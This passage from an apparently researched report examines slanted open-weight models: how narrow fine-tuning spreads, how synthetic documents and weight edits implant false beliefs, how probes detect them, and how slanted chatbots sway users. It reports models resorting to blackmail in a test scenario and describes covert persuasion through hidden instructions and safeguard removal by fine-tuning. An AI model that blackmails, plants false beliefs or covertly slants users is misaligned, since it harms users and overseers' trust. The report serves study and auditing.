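They then froze the general neurons and repeated the right-leaning training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the typical change on untrained topics fell from 0.63 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, while freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't reduce it. Zhang and colleagues report this as a reduction of about 20 per cent, but the drop is 0.21 points, or about a third. The general neurons therefore matter, but most of the spread occurred even when they were frozen. Some of the spread may also come from overlap between topics. For example, one question filed under crime, about whether courts treat Black people fairly, is also about race.

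### When the spread has no direction

Narrow training doesn't always spread along the associations a person would expect. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, using just under 100 examples for each. Terry expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

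Both models' political answers changed in similar ways, with no clear partisan direction. Both supported gun rights and abortion more than the original model did. Some of their explanations made no sense. The coastal model replied "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection" when asked why it had given abortion the highest rating.

Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, since the original model's usual answer was that it had none, or that training may have made them less coherent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an idea similar to the second explanation, that fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to keep different characters distinct as well as move it towards a new one. The country-music model may have behaved differently because of its training data. The music answers included reasons, such as a preference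 for songs whose lyrics "aren't filthy", which reveal more about the speaker than a team's name does.

### Why did another study find that political content made no difference?

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* seems to contradict Graham and colleagues. Its non-political control data moved the models' scores about as often as its political data did. Averaged across four models and the test's two axes, the control data caused a significant shift in 81 per cent of tasks and the political data in 75 per cent.

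Those figures measure how often the models moved, not whether they ended up in the same place. On the social axis, the models trained on political data differed significantly from those trained on control data in 13 of 15 direct comparisons. The political content may not be the cause, because two neutral datasets could also have very different effects. Training on film reviews moved Mistral's economic score by 0.43 points, while training on summaries of scientific papers moved it by 4.28.

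The studies differ most in their data. The political datasets in the factor analysis didn't consistently argue for one side. In one of them, the model learned to label news articles as left, right or centre, which doesn't train it to adopt any of those positions. Every answer in Graham and colleagues' slanted economics datasets came from the same point of view.

The size of the effect probably depends on which models are tested. The factor analysis used compressed models with 4 to 8 billion weights, and Graham and colleagues found much weaker effects in Gemma than in GPT-4.1. The training methods also differed, so model size may not explain the difference.

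The test has weaknesses, which "What can be learned by questioning the model?" describes, but it can't explain the whole conflict because Graham and colleagues used it too. On its economic axis, where −10 is furthest left, the original GPT-4.1 scored −8.38. Fine-tuning on left-leaning economics moved the score to −10.00 and fine-tuning on country music moved it to +3.38, as their account predicts. But right-leaning economics moved it to −4.00 and balanced economics to −3.50. That comparison supports the factor analysis, because the score moved by more than four points in both cases and the slant of the data made almost no difference. The two studies are compatible if one-sided data can push a model in a particular direction while almost any fine-tuning can change its test score.

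### What this means for detection

An auditor who questions a model only about its declared subject may miss the slant. A company that trains an HR assistant would check its advice on hiring, but the side effects could appear in its answers about criminal justice. As with Arete, ability tests are unlikely to help, because every model in Graham and colleagues' study except the food-pseudoscience one scored within a percentage point of the original in mathematics. Screening the training data for harmful content may not help either. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran a safety classifier on their false news facts, it flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any set.

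The publisher may not know about the slant, and so may leave it out of the model card without intending to deceive. An auditor who finds an undeclared slant therefore has not shown that anyone hid it.

An auditor looking for such side effects needs to ask about many subjects, even seemingly irrelevant ones, and compare the answers with the starting model's. The auditor also needs a control fine-tune. The balanced economics model moved almost five points to the right on the political compass test, and without a control an auditor could take that as proof that its publisher had used right-wing material.

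## How firmly does the model hold its new beliefs?

A fine-tuned model may give the false answer "450°F" when asked how hot an oven should be for a cake, then write "350°F" in the next recipe. Another might use the false temperature in every recipe and defend it when a baker objects. The two models differ in what Slocum and colleagues call belief depth, which is how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. "Belief" here describes what a model writes and computes, and doesn't imply that it has a mind.

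They judge depth by three criteria. A deep belief affects related tasks in which nobody mentions the claim, it withstands challenges, and its internal representation resembles that of a known truth. They tested 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility:

- After the cutoff: events later than the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
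- Before the cutoff: conceivable but false recent events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down the LIV Golf league in 2022.
- Subtle: technical claims that sound right, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Egregious: claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B and implanted one claim at a time by one of three methods: a system prompt (the best of 20 that Claude wrote), direct edits to the weights with AlphaEdit, or synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). The false cake temperature, one of the 24 claims, shows how each test works.

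### Using the claim

The researchers first gave the model practical tasks, such as writing a web page with a sample baking recipe. They then asked about consequences of the claim, such as which heat-safety rules a commercial bakery needs. Finally, they asked for rough estimates that depend on the claim only through several steps, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

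Prompting and SDF both did well on these tests, except on egregious claims. AlphaEdit did poorly. Claims that SDF implanted using English documents also appeared in answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. High scores on events after the training cutoff are weaker evidence than high scores on other claims, because the unmodified model often preferred the false version too. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so it seemed more likely that these events had never happened.

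Varying the documents made a large difference. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of one text, it answered direct questions about as well as one trained on 40,000 varied documents, but it used the claim much less in related tasks. Consistency between documents also helped, whereas attributing the claim to respected institutions had little effect. Training on a movement's whole library may therefore change a model more deeply than training on its slogans, even if both models answer direct questions the same way.

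### Surviving a challenge

The second group of tests distinguished SDF from prompting. In one, the system prompt included a warning that the model had just been fine-tuned on something false and an instruction to answer from common sense and first principles. Prompted models often dropped the claim, while SDF models mostly kept it. After the warning, for example, a prompted model correctly answered that in August 2022 Kansas voters had rejected an amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution, but an SDF model trained on the opposite claim still answered that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent.

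SDF models also kept their new beliefs when a second model argued against them over four turns. They often argued back, using supporting details from the invented documents. For the cake belief, these could include the claim that high heat makes a cake rise quickly and gives it a dark crust.

Egregious claims were less stable. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text containing it. A tester who used only one of these tasks would have wrongly predicted how the model behaved on the other.

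Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and found that none of four methods for making it reason longer consistently reduced its belief in them. In one example, the model wrote that 350°F was the common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. Models changed position during their reasoning in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. The team stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model only repeated itself after that. Later models reason far longer and more productively, so this result may not hold for them.

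Documents in the prompt had more effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, SDF models gave up the false claim much more often. But a search that returned the false account shifted the unmodified model's answers to a similar degree, so this doesn't show that the SDF models recognised the truth. The result suggests that a retuned model will show less of its slant when it can search the web, at least if the search finds pages that contradict it. This wouldn't apply to Enoch running offline on a phone, because it couldn't search the web.

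The researchers also tested whether SDF only teaches a model to pretend that a claim is true. They told an unmodified model to pretend, then put it in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. It dropped subtle and before-cutoff claims more often than the SDF models did, so SDF does more than teach a model to pretend, at least for claims at those two levels.

How well a claim took hold depended on the starting model's factual prior, meaning the probability it gave to the false answer before any training, when offered a choice between the true and false ones. This prior accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most of the later tests. The model's own rating of a claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

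### Truth probes

A model could learn to assert a claim while still representing it as false. To check for this, researchers use a truth probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input:

p(true) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at the last token of a statement, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The researchers fit w and b on statements they know to be true or false, then apply the probe to new ones.

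Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and then used it on the implanted claims. For example, a multiple-choice question about cake temperature becomes two statements, one ending in 350°F and the other in 450°F. A claim counts as implanted only if the probe labels the false statement true and the true statement false. The probe usually did this with both SDF and prompting, except for the most egregious claims. Because prompted models passed this test and then gave up their claims when challenged, passing it is poor evidence that a model holds a claim firmly.

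Adversarial probing is a stricter method that tests whether any single direction in the activations separates implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. The team implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which the model had received no training. They fitted a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic, so the probe had to judge each topic using only what it had learned from the others. They included the 20 true claims so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which topics had come from synthetic documents.

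These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed only claims that SDF had implanted at the two most plausible levels: all the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff claims. They probably missed these because the model had learned little or nothing in pretraining that contradicted them. With a claim like the false law of gravity, much of the older knowledge remains alongside the new claim.

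But a model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a claim that a probe can single out. The team found that one adversarial probe had learned features linked to truth and falsehood, but also features for hypothetical situations and for how ordinary a text was. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than normal web pages do, so some of the probe's success may reflect how the documents were written.

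### Signs that a model registers a claim as false

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked for more direct signs of disbelief in versions of Qwen3-8B. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, to measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", or their Chinese equivalents, appeared as the model processed an answer.

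An SDF model showed little sign of falsity for the claim it had been trained on, but the signal still appeared for other false claims, so the training had not disabled the signal in general. Because a model rarely writes an answer based on a claim it rejects, the researchers had it process answers written by another model in those cases. Part of the signal could therefore come from reading text the model would not have produced itself.

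A weak falsity signal doesn't guarantee a firm belief either. Sutradhar and Roger also used documents about many claims to train a model to accept whatever claim appeared between special tags in its prompt. With 10,000 training claims, the model acted on new tagged claims without citing the prompt as its source in 86 per cent of answers to simple questions, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. The falsity signal for tagged claims was about as low as in an SDF model trained on the claim. But when a user asked "Are you sure?" and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite, the model abandoned the claim more often than the SDF models did.

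### Losing track of what is real

SDF can also damage knowledge unrelated to the implanted claim. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, asked models whether various people, companies, places and objects were real or fictional, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Qwen3-14B originally gave Harry Potter a 1 per cent chance of being real, but gave 55 per cent after training on documents about unrelated subjects. The figure for the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3 to 53 per cent.

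They call this reality drift and measure it in two steps:

separation = average P(real) for real things − average P(real) for unreal things

reality drift = separation before training − separation after training

In the experiments that gave those figures, the documents described AI systems with hidden habits, such as promoting themselves. The separation between real and made-up things fell from 87 to 31 points, averaged over four such habits. The documents treated invented companies and products as real, and the models may have learned to do the same with other unfamiliar names. A second set of experiments implanted five ordinary false claims, and the separation fell only from 87 to 67 points.

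The cause appears to be applying SDF to a model that has already had chat training, which is what Slocum and colleagues did. Nutter and colleagues tried an alternative they call grafting. They trained on the documents using the pretrained-only model, recorded the change in its weights, Δ, and added it to the chat-trained model:

W(grafted) = W(chat-trained) + Δ

The table gives averages for the five false claims in Qwen3-14B. Decisiveness measures how consistently a model chooses between two items, from 0 (random) to 100 (always the same choice). Ability combines tests of knowledge, instruction-following and tool use.

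| Version | Belief in the false claims | Real v. made-up separation | Decisiveness | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 87 | 65 | 79 |
| SDF on the chat-trained model | 93 | 67 | 31 | 64 |
| Grafted | 82 | 81 | 60 | 78 |

Grafting implanted the claims almost as well and did much less damage. An easier remedy is to start every training document with a tag, which teaches the model to link the documents' style and subject to the tag. In tests on the models with hidden habits, tags removed much of the drift but also weakened the intended behaviour. Slocum and colleagues used such a tag and mixed in ordinary web pages, so their models may have been damaged less.

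Sutradhar and Roger found the same loss of separation in their own SDF models, but scores on three standard ability tests barely changed, so a publisher who runs only such tests could miss the damage. The damage also makes slanted models harder to study, because errors such as an invented court ruling or a claim that a fictional company exists may be side effects of the training method and not part of the worldview the maker intended.

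### What happens after more training?

Anyone can fine-tune a published model again, for instance to make it better at customer service. That later training may weaken or remove what the first maker taught it.

The most detailed evidence comes from knowledge editing. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), Wen and Zhang changed 50 facts that GPT-2 XL knew well, such as which company developed Windows Mobile, then fine-tuned the model on unrelated material. They also tracked 100 facts they had not edited. Editing alone reduced the share of unedited facts the model got right from 100 to about 80 per cent, and fine-tuning hardly changed that share. Fine-tuning generally eroded the edited facts more, though how much depended on the editing method and the new training data. Freezing the first 40 of the model's 48 layers during fine-tuning preserved edited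 facts as well as unedited ones, but a maker who publishes a model can't make later users freeze them.

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of models, editing methods and training. They compared AlphaEdit with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads many edits across several layers. The table gives the percentage of edits that worked in Llama 2 7B before and after LoRA fine-tuning on common-sense questions.

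| Number of edits | MEMIT before | MEMIT after | AlphaEdit before | AlphaEdit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.0 | 76.3 | 93.3 | 58.0 |
| 1,000 | 51.4 | 46.5 | 93.2 | 50.5 |
| 10,000 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 84.3 | 46.0 |

AlphaEdit's edits decayed much more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit stores new facts in directions that existing knowledge barely uses, so later training can overwrite those directions with little effect on anything else the model does. But AlphaEdit also started with a higher score, and with 1,000 edits or more, the two methods ended up within about four points of each other.

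The pattern varied between models. In GPT-J, 1,000 edits by either method lost 14.6 points after LoRA training. When training adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA, only about 22 per cent of 100 edits still worked in Llama 2, whichever method had made them, compared with about 98 per cent in GPT-J. These are small models from 2019 to 2023, and their results differ so much that it is risky to predict what would happen in a current model.

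Sometimes later training made edits work better. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning all the weights raised the edits' success rate from 77.9 to 81.2 per cent. One edit was supposed to change the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, but the edited model output "United States". After fine-tuning on unrelated questions, it output "English". Cheng and colleagues think edits made together can interfere with each other, so erasing some of them lets others take effect.

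Erasing an edit doesn't always bring back the original answer. One edit changed a model's answer about where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning erased the edit, the model answered London. A user who tries to train a slant out of a model could similarly end up with answers that are neither the maker's nor the starting model's.

### Do trained-in claims last longer than edits?

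In a newer SDF experiment by Nutter and colleagues, the factual content survived chat training. They trained a pretrained-only Qwen3-14B on documents describing an AI that cares about animal welfare, then on 200,000 chat examples. The finished model assigned names invented in the documents a 94 to 95 per cent probability of being real, compared with 53 per cent for a control model not trained on the documents.

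The value survived less well. The model scored 46 and the control 29 on a 100-point scale of how clearly their answers showed the trained behaviour. When the team instead applied the change produced by the document training to the control model after its chat training, that model scored 72. The documents were the same in both cases, so the chat training that followed them in the first case probably weakened the value.

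A much larger model showed similar erosion. Another team had trained a 120-billion-weight Nemotron model on documents about the values it should have, then released copies from several stages of its training. The main test was a scenario in which the model can resort to blackmail:

| Stage | Control | Trained on values documents | Values training added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 19% | 0% | – |
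| After supervised training | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

The documents prevented blackmail completely at first, but only slightly reduced it after supervised training. With 400 runs per model, the 5.5-point difference at that stage could be chance. The gap after reinforcement learning is too large to be chance, so some of the effect lasted. Blackmail also became more common in the control, so later training made it more likely regardless of what the model had learned before.

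Most published retuned models were trained in a different order. Satoshi 7B and Arete, for example, started from models that already had chat training, so the risk to their slant comes from any training a later user adds. A few thousand customer-service examples would probably weaken the slant less than 200,000 examples of general chat training, but that is a guess. Nous published Arete's evaluation, so it would be easy to test this by fine-tuning Arete on unrelated data and measuring whether Qwen's old answers about China return.

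### Quantisation

Quantising a model, which means rounding its weights, can also bring back behaviour that its maker had trained away, as seems to have happened in the quantised copy of R1 1776.

A made-up example shows why the result is hard to predict. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.075 and 0.075. Four bits allow 16 values, so each step is 0.15/15 = 0.01. If fine-tuning moved every weight by 0.001, about nine in ten would round to the same value as before and one in ten would move by a full step, so the average change would still be 0.001. But rounding also shifts each weight by up to 0.005, five times as much as fine-tuning did. A change that follows a consistent pattern across many weights can still survive this noise, but a weaker one may be lost.

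A strong, widespread slant should therefore survive better than a subtle correction, though one case and a calculation are weak evidence for this. A test of Enoch's published 4-bit file already includes any effect of the rounding.

### Merging

If two fine-tunes share a starting model W and changed it by Δ₁ and Δ₂, merging them by averaging gives:

W + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂

Averaging two models halves any change that only one of them learned but keeps the changes they share at full strength. If both models have the same slant, averaging could therefore preserve it while diluting their other peculiarities.

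Grafting, like merging, adds a change learned in one model to the weights of another. It carried over factual claims better than behaviour. In the experiments with hidden habits, the grafted Llama 3.3 70B gave names from the documents a 98 per cent chance of being real, slightly more than after ordinary SDF. But its score for showing the habits was only 43, compared with 75 after ordinary SDF and 27 for the original model. The difference between the two methods was much smaller in Qwen.

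A change can also be present in a model without showing in its answers. Nutter and colleagues trained a pretrained-only Qwen model on bad medical advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment, and added the resulting change to the chat-trained version. At normal strength, 0.13 per cent of answers were misaligned. When they multiplied the change by three, the figure rose to 15.8 per cent, about the same as after training the chat model directly. A merge that seems free of a contributor's slant might therefore still contain part of it, and someone who later increased that contributor's share could bring it out.

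Grafting moves a change between versions of a single model, whereas the latest Ostrich moves changes from older Qwen releases to a newer one. How much of those changes survives probably depends on how similar the releases are internally, and releases with the same layer sizes can still differ internally.

### From single facts to worldviews

Most of this evidence concerns isolated factual claims. Slocum and colleagues say they did not study larger, interconnected sets of beliefs, or beliefs about what is right. The studies of hidden habits and values come closer to ideology, but concern for animals and avoiding blackmail are not political outlooks or theories of medicine.

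Some of the findings suggest that a model could come to hold a worldview firmly. The documents that implant claims best are varied and consistent with each other, and a political movement's own writings often are too. A worldview also supplies the kind of supporting detail that SDF models used to defend their claims. And training in a political outlook doesn't have to overcome near-unanimous contradiction in the pretraining data, as it does with the false law of gravity. The model has already been trained on the work of many Marxists and many libertarians, so further training may only need to make one way of writing more likely.

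The amounts of data fit this explanation. SDF typically needed 1 to 5 million tokens of documents to implant a single false claim. WokeAI's whole training run for Tankie processed at most about 3.9 million tokens, counting repeats. Chat answers may teach faster than documents, but a run this small still probably taught the model to speak as a Marxist and draw on what it already knew about Marxism, rather than teaching it a large set of new facts.

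Other findings suggest that the change is shallower. The models trained on documents about factory farming and medical overdiagnosis failed the first criterion of depth, because their new attitudes didn't carry over to other tasks. Nutter and colleagues found that a value faded under training that left factual content intact. Nous also changed Arete's political answers easily, which suggests that a later user could change them again.

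The tests only partly apply to views about values. A truth probe makes sense for the claim that a herb cures diabetes but not for the view that parents should decide whether to vaccinate. A tester can still apply the first two criteria to such a view by checking whether it affects related tasks and whether it survives an opponent's arguments. But if a model changes its mind in response to a good argument about values, its original view wasn't necessarily superficial. People do the same, and many would count it in the model's favour.

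A single depth score for a whole model would also hide differences in how firmly it holds each belief, because the beliefs vary widely in plausibility. Enoch's claim that temperatures had not risen for two decades contradicts a great deal of pretraining text. If Enoch behaves like the models in these experiments, it should abandon that claim fairly easily when a user supplies the temperature record. Its distrust of the institutions that keep the record would be harder to change, since no single document refutes it and the model can use it to dismiss the evidence.

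## Do slanted models change what their users believe?

People who talk to a chatbot that argues for one side change their stated views, often by around ten points on a 100-point scale. But most of the evidence comes from paid participants and from models that researchers had told to persuade. When one team hid the persuasion in everyday use for eight weeks, the effect almost disappeared. None of the experiments described here used Enoch, Tankie or any other published retuned model, so they are only indirect evidence of what such models do to their users.

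### Can further training make a small model more persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

The team tried two ways of making Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, more persuasive. One was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 conversations that had changed people's minds. The other left Llama's weights unchanged and added a second model, trained on about 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would persuade a user most. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 replies and the second model picked one.

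Picking replies raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning made no significant difference in this model or in a Llama 50 times its size. Publishing Llama's weights therefore can't pass on the method that worked. The second model was a version of GPT-4o, which runs only on OpenAI's service. But the fine-tuning taught Llama how successful persuaders write, on many issues and for both sides, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a maker trains a model to favour one side.

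Models persuaded mainly by supplying information. People changed their views more when a model made more checkable claims, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Picking replies lowered the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points. When the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, the most persuasive of their eight strategies, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Telling the larger Llama to fabricate evidence did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims.

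A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. The team didn't run this follow-up on the small Llama.

### Slanted information and advice

Slant can also affect people who only want information or advice. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) used hidden instructions to slant GPT-3.5 to the left or right. They gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans either a slanted version or a neutral one. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services. On average, Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

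The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, such as security or fairness. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only straight after the conversations, so the changes may not have lasted.

In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), 695 registered American voters discussed the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers hadn't slanted the models, but all three tended to favour Biden. Another 240 people wrote down their political thoughts instead. Compared with that group, five exchanges with a model raised support for Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points out of 100, depending on the model. Among those who talked to a model, Biden's lead over Trump grew from 0.7 to 4.6 per cent. The lead grew by more than the average shift because about a quarter of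 the undecided participants moved to Biden, and even a slight preference counted as a vote. This study had no later follow-up either.

Models that favoured Biden more strongly weren't always more persuasive. Llama favoured him most and moved undecided voters furthest, but it had the least effect on Trump supporters, some of whom became more committed to Trump after arguing with a model. GPT-4 favoured Biden least, yet it raised Trump supporters' leaning towards Biden from 8.2 to 11.5 per cent.

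Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found no such effect from unmodified models that weren't told to take a side. Their results were precise enough to rule out any effect as large as the minimum they had decided in advance would matter. When they told models to argue one side of a policy issue, American voters moved more than 10 percentage points further than after an ordinary conversation. The two studies used different models and subjects, and a model's lean may be more likely to show in a conversation about two candidates than in one about a single policy.

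A retuned model probably falls between these two conditions. Tankie has no standing instruction to persuade anyone, but its answers are far more one-sided than an ordinary chatbot's.

### Conspiracy theories and health

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments closest to Enoch's subject matter, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with extra training to remove its safeguards. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1.

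Removing the safeguards made little difference, since the ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points with the same instructions. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief by more than that. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore train a model to resist such a request, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove that resistance with further training.

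Telling the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced the rise in belief to 4.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that fabrication didn't help, probably because they studied different topics. Both sides of a policy debate can usually cite true facts, whereas about nine in ten of these conspiracy theories were false. By the same reasoning, a model limited to true claims could argue for lower taxes more easily than it could argue that a herb cures diabetes. The remaining 4.6-point rise shows that a model can still promote false beliefs under this limit. It could do so by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

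Each participant who had heard the case for a conspiracy then had a second conversation, which corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief to 5.8 points below where it had started. Because all of these participants were corrected, the experiments could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted otherwise. Enoch users get no such correction unless they look for one.

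There is less evidence on health. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants had to choose between two food supplements, one of which worked better but had a higher risk of side effects. Gemini had a hidden instruction to promote one of the two supplements, and a comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

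When the instructions also told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, it reversed people's preferences more often than the cards did. Without that instruction, it was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Neither version made people significantly more willing to give up part of their payment for a trial of the supplement. The supplements were invented, so participants had no earlier beliefs about them. Because the cards were slanted too, the experiment measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading and doesn't show how slanted advice compares with neutral advice.

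In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conversations with a chatbot weakened conspiracy beliefs about health among people in the US and UK who had negative attitudes to the Covid-19 vaccine. People's views on vaccination can evidently shift in a conversation, but the experiment didn't test whether a model like Enoch could shift them the other way.

### Does it matter that people choose these models?

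In all these experiments, the researchers chose which model each participant talked to. People who download Tankie or Ostrich usually know about its slant beforehand. This supports an argument that such models do limited harm, because most of their users already share their slant and people who disagree with it stay away.

Some of the results fit this argument. Biden supporters in Potter and colleagues' experiment began and ended at 93.1 per cent support. In Fisher and colleagues' other task, which asked for opinions on little-known policies, Republicans who talked to the conservative version became no more supportive of conservative policies than those who talked to the neutral one.

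Telling people that a chatbot is biased or meant to persuade them also makes it less persuasive, at least for some people. In an experiment described in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), short messages suggesting that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party reduced its success in correcting people's beliefs by 28 per cent. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) likewise reports that a chatbot was less persuasive after people learned it was meant to persuade them. Some participants in that test saw its exact instructions.

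But these findings are less reassuring about people who share the model's outlook. The messages about ChatGPT described it as an opponent, but a reader who shares Tankie's politics could take its label as a reason to trust it. Biden supporters had almost no room to move up the scale, but many said the conversation had strengthened their views. In the budget task, Republicans who consulted the conservative version shifted money towards conservative priorities. So a model can change what people decide even when it agrees with their general outlook. For example, a model may not make someone who already distrusts doctors distrust them more, but it could still talk that person out of a particular treatment.

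Not everyone who uses a slanted model agrees with it. Some will be curious or undecided, like the people in Costello and colleagues' experiments, who moved by more than ten points. Others will use a model that someone else chose. For example, etemiz recommends Ostrich to homeschoolers, and in many homes a parent would presumably pick the model.

### What if users don't know?

The main reply to the self-selection argument is that a company can build an open-weight model into an app, a tutoring service or a help desk without telling users which model it is. The company may not know about a slant that came from a merge or from narrow training on another subject. The phones sold with Enoch installed are a mild example, since their seller advertises the model. No undisclosed use of this kind has been documented for the models described above.

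Users might not notice that a model is slanted. In Fisher and colleagues' study, 54 per cent of those who talked to a slanted version recognised the slant, and their views shifted about as much as the views of those who didn't. That comparison is weak, because the groups were small and noticing the slant wasn't randomly assigned. Participants in Costello and colleagues' first experiment rated the model as about equally unbiased whether it had argued for their conspiracy theory or against it. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that slanted framing is often hard to spot in a single answer, because each caveat or choice of emphasis is defensible by itself.

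*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the best test of hidden slant in everyday use. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, which registered voters from three American states used for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

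Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. That effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

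One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's chatbot. Even then, 40 per cent never saw a mention. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who received the argument was only 0.068 standard deviations. The hidden mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

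Users in the hidden-persuasion group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as the other users during the experiment.

These results make it unlikely that a company could covertly change many minds on one political issue through a general-purpose chatbot. They are weaker evidence about a retuned model in a specialised product. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to work its subject into conversations about other things, but people who open a health app have already raised the subject and want a full answer. A slanted health model could give them a detailed, one-sided reply every time, which is closer to the open conversation than to the hidden mentions. A worldview would also come up more often than a single policy. However, participants knew they were in a study and were paid to have at least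 ten conversations a week, which probably gave the chatbot more chances to mention its subject than it would normally have.

### The missing field evidence

None of these experiments recorded a real vote, a refused vaccine or an abandoned treatment, and none followed people who had chosen a retuned model for themselves. They show that harm is possible, but not that any published retuned model has caused it. The low download counts don't rule this out, because even a few users could be seriously harmed.

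The gap exists partly for ethical reasons. Researchers can't leave people with a false medical belief to see what they do, which is why Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims and Akbulut and colleagues invented their supplements. A trial of a political model would be easier to justify. Researchers could recruit people who already want to use Tankie, give half of them Tankie and the other half the model it was tuned from, and compare their views several months later. For a health model, they would probably have to observe people who chose to use it on their own, and it would be hard to separate the model's influence from the beliefs that led those people to download it.

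## What do the model card and the files reveal?

A parent or a company choosing an open-weight model can check a lot before running it. But most of what they find is the publisher's own account, and the model hub verifies very little of it.

### What to look at, in order

The publisher's account page lists everything it has uploaded, which can reveal a purpose that a single card leaves out. For example, davidafrica has uploaded several "fourchan" models with different random seeds, which suggests an experiment, though any one of them might look like an enthusiast's work. Publishers also change names, so someone who checked only etemiz's account could miss the warning on the early Ostrich card from some1nostr.

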